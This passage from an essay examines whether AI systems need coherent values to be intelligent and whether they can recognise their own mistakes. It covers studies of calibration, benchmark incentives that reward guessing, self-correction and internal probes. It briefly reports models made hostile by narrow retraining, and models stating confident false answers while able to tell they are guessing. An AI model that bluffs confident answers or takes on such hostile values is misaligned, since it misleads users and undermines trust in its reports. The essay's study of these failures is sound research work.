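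The effect on coherence is harder to assess. A model that gives a hostile answer one time in five has less stable values, in one sense, than a model that never does. Yet training on code also affected the model's advice about money, which suggests that many of its evaluations are connected. They don't all lie on a single scale from good to evil, though, because Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways.

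These experiments give the orthogonality thesis some support, since a modest amount of training made a model's values much worse but left it able to hold a conversation. They don't show whether a model could lose coherent values altogether and stay intelligent, because the retrained models' choices were still largely consistent.

### How much coherence ability needs

If intelligence required near-perfect coherence, GPT-5.4 would not count as intelligent, since about four in ten of its curves contained a dip even with reasoning. Yet it can solve problems that most people can't. People with prefrontal damage also had more circular preferences than others, but they were plainly thinking.

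None of these studies refutes the weaker claim that an intelligent system needs some order in its evaluations. The version of GLM-4.5 that had learned only to predict text comes closest to being a counterexample, because nearly 90% of its curves contained a dip. But in 99% of the series, the step helped predict its choices, so they were far from random.

These studies were unlikely to refute the weaker claim, however. Language models learn from human writing, and almost everyone who writes about poverty wants less of it. A model can pick up coherent preferences from the same text it learns history and programming from. We would then find coherent preferences and ability together even if neither required the other.

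A better test would separate coherence from ability. Researchers could train a model to answer every question about its preferences at random and then check whether it could still prove theorems, which it probably could. A defender of the precondition might reply that the model would still have to rank one line of proof above another, and that intelligence needs this kind of evaluation. That is a good reply, but it changes which evaluations matter. A system that solves problems has to tell better steps from worse ones, but it can do that without settled views on other things, including cruelty.

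## Whether current AI systems can tell when they are mistaken

Suppose the insurance assistant tells a customer that her policy pays up to £5,000 for a burst pipe, when the real limit is £8,000. It might have told her that it was only 60% sure. It might reread its answer, notice the mistake and correct it. Or it might find that it had used last year's policy, and then check everything else it took from that document.

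Expressing doubt that matches one's error rate, finding an error in one's own work, and revising the assumption that produced it are three different abilities, and having one doesn't guarantee the others. A weather forecaster may know that she is wrong about one day in five without knowing which days. All three abilities involve judging what is correct, and none requires a view about how the company should treat its customers.

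### Confidence and accuracy

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. If only 60 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Calibration isn't enough, though. A model that gets 70% of a test right and says "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence tells us nothing about which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The model that always says 70% scores:

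0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

If it said 90% whenever it was right and 20% whenever it was wrong, it would score only 0.019.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on trivia, reading, logic and other tasks. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one task, the models guessed how long someone of a given age and sex would live and estimated how likely the guess was to be close enough. When the guess had to be within a year, they were on average 34% confident, but the true probability, based on life tables, was about 10%. Over the whole task, reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models.

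Two studies tested newer models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read values from pictures of charts. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's estimates of its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometry with its results.

| Task | Model | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Michael's tests | 11 models | 88% | 79% |
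| Lifespans | 5 reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Lifespans | 6 chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% |
| Charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Open conjectures | One frontier model | 61.7% | 10.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally confident about the charts, but Gemini made more than five times as many mistakes. The model that tried the conjectures was far too confident, though its estimates were still somewhat informative. It solved about 5% of the problems it gave itself a 50–59% chance of solving, and three of the eight it gave itself an 80–89% chance of solving. These rates are rough because it solved only nine problems in total.

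ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 new multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking answers at random and stating 25% confidence.

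The near-tie with the volunteer makes Gemini look better at judging its own answers than it was, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 just by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right, so the same method would have scored 0.208. The volunteer therefore gained much more from telling good answers from doubtful ones. This was only one person, who had a minute per question and could use the internet, but the comparison shows that a system can score well without being good at telling which of its answers are wrong.

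Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives it a calibration error of 51 points, roughly the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* showed errors from 20 to 89 points in late 2026, with an error of 39 for the most accurate model. The test exaggerates overconfidence because its organisers kept only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. A lower calibration error can also be misleading. If a model always reports 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 10% to 50% halves the gap without making it any better at recognising its mistakes.

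### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two parts, the first of which concerns learning from text. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a general pattern, so a model that has seen it once, or never, has little basis for an answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only learned to predict text to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They think a finished system could avoid such errors by saying "I don't know".

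The second part explains why finished systems often don't say it. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. Its expected score is:

- if it guesses: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3
- if it says "I don't know": 0

On 100 such questions, a model that guesses scores about 30 points and makes about 70 false statements, while a model that answers "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who choose the higher-scoring model will therefore choose the one that guesses.

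Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 50% makes the deduction 1 point, and the guess is then worth:

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

So the model should decline. With a threshold of 20%, a wrong answer loses only a quarter of a point and guessing gains 0.125 points on average, so the model should answer. The rule makes answering worthwhile exactly when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold.

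*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the same incentive can enter training directly. If a program rewards a model only for matching the correct number in a maths problem, the model never gets a reward for declining to answer. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* gives an example of how an accuracy score can hide errors. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had a higher accuracy score than a small GPT-5 model, but it was wrong 75% of the time, while the GPT-5 model declined more often and made fewer mistakes.

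This account explains why models guess, but it doesn't explain as well why they sound sure. An answer like "My best guess is 3 July, but I'm only 30% sure" would earn the same point as stating the date flatly. Something else must encourage the confident tone, and a likely cause is raters who prefer confident answers.

The incentive also means that a model could give a false answer even if it can tell it is guessing. A student who bluffs in an exam may know which answers she made up. To find out whether a model can tell, we have to change the incentive, and some tests now do. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test that penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't answer correctly. The lowest rate listed in April 2026 by Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, was 17%.

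Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a much lower figure for an unreleased Google model on an updated version of the test. If a model with that rate knew the answers to 50 of 100 questions, it would answer about two of the other 50 wrongly and decline 48. This is a news report about a model that outsiders can't yet use, so it needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, models can learn to recognise many of the gaps in their factual knowledge, though noticing a flaw in a long argument may be harder.

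### Finding an error and fixing it

A model may revise an answer after seeing outside information, such as search results or an error message from a program it wrote, or after only rereading its work. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that only rereading directly tests whether the model can recognise its mistakes by itself.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models were poor at telling when they were mistaken. As *AhaPro* (2026) recounts, the models were unreliable without outside feedback and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. For example, a model that got 70 of 100 questions right would drop to 69 if it reviewed its answers and fixed 20% of its mistakes (six) but spoiled 10% of its correct answers (seven). Another study that *AhaPro* cites found that models corrected their reasoning better when someone told them where the error was,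 so finding the mistake was at least part of the problem.

Those findings describe models that mostly answered straight away. Reasoning models now write out long chains of steps, and often recheck a step and change course before they answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out and reliably gives the correct answer, 1. Researchers have also used rewards to train models specifically to correct themselves over several attempts. The enactivist claim that language models can't evaluate their outputs without an external signal is therefore too strong, because models can learn from signals in training to check their answers later without one.

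The improvement is uneven. Self-correction seems most promising when the model can check an explicit requirement, such as whether a poem has fourteen lines. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cites evidence that models still miss their own mistakes in complex problems, and that self-correction can lower scores on harder tests. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models, including reasoning models, were less accurate when their self-corrections were longer. As in the study of random errors, length may only be a sign that a problem was hard.

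Outside information still helps. *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, in The Decoder, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gave false or unsupported information in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. The errors it made with search included claims attributed to real sources that didn't support them, so the model didn't always check its claims against the evidence available to it.

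There is less evidence about the third ability, revising the assumption behind an error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step where a mistake becomes visible from the step where it began. Suppose the assistant calculates that the company owes a customer −£200. The negative payment is the visible error, but the mistake began when the assistant deducted the policy's £250 excess once for each damaged room. Changing −£200 to £0 would remove the visible error but still underpay the customer.

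*AhaPro* tests something close to this with rebuses, puzzles that represent words with pictures and letters. It takes a model to the point where its interpretation conflicts with the puzzle, then varies whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning and whether it gets help from a separate search for other answers. If a model succeeds only when its earlier reasoning is removed, that reasoning was probably holding it back. In the study of open conjectures, the model was often as confident in a plausible reduction, which turns one problem into another, as it would be in a complete proof. A mathematician revising her assumptions would ask whether the second problem was any easier.

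### Signals that the answer doesn't express

A model may also hold information about its errors that doesn't show in its answers. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple program trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model judged 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions did, and each of the others contained one change that made the argument invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. But its internal activity differed between valid and invalid conclusions, and the difference disappeared only at the last step, when the model produced its answer. Suppose it gave "yes" a probability of 95% for valid conclusions and 70% for invalid ones. It would always answer "yes", but the probabilities would still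 separate the two groups.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work in which models internally ranked the correct fact first but still failed to state it. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a probe's Brier score improved from 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. Part of that improvement could come from the larger model being right more often.

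A probe can predict a model's errors by detecting that a question is hard, without detecting anything about the model's own mistake. Similarly, a teacher can predict that most of her class will get a hard question wrong without looking at anyone's paper. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes checking for this by training a second probe on a different model reading the same question. If the second probe predicts the first model's errors equally well, the signal probably comes from the question.

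*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal states early in its reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions, once the researcher had allowed for difficulty. They still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the *same* question, which difficulty can't explain. So the model had some information about its particular answer, but less than a simple probe result would suggest. Such signals may also be narrow, since *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that truth signals often transfer poorly from one set of questions to another.

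Researchers may detect a real signal of error inside a model even if that signal plays no part in what the model does. In an experiment described in *Not One Belief*, models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. Their stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether they were right. In Google's Gemma models, the researchers could change how often a model declined to give its answer by altering the internal activity associated with stated confidence.

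This is some evidence against the sceptical view in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) that a model's stated confidence is only generated text reflecting how people express confidence. At least in Gemma, stated confidence is related to how the model decides. But the sceptics are right that confidence can depend on the wrong things. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that suppressing certain phrases in models' reasoning improved calibration more than letting them reason normally. The models, like people, seem to become confident partly because of what they say while reasoning.

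### What Haugeland and Smith ask for

Smith wants a system to doubt an appearance, such as a coffee cup that seems to leap by itself, and to defer to reality when the two conflict. Current systems partly meet this requirement. They can lower their confidence, decline to answer, and revise a program that fails a test, but they do so unreliably, especially on hard problems and when nothing outside them reveals the mistake. People are also overconfident on hard problems, so a standard that excludes these systems for that reason might exclude people too.

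The same evidence bears on the ordinary responsibility Haugeland describes for making claims fit observations. A reasoning model that finds and repairs a bad step does what his technician does when she discovers she misread the thermometer. A model isn't doing this if it reports 98% confidence whether or not it has read the chart correctly.

None of these studies shows a model taking the deeper responsibility of giving up a whole theory. Dropping a mistaken reading of a picture puzzle is a small step in that direction, but it doesn't require the model to revise what counts as a rebus or a solution. Researchers could test for this deeper responsibility by giving a model data that fit no existing theory and seeing whether it patches an old theory or proposes a new one. The same test would address Smith's demand that a system notice when its list of explanations is inadequate. Failure would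 reveal a serious limit, though most people have the same limit.

Current models have some of the disposition to find and correct mistakes, but no behavioural test could show that a system also has a personal stake in being right. Even if a model caught every mistake it made, Haugeland could still say that it didn't give a damn. Probes wouldn't settle the matter either, because a system could contain a signal that predicts its errors without that signal mattering to it.
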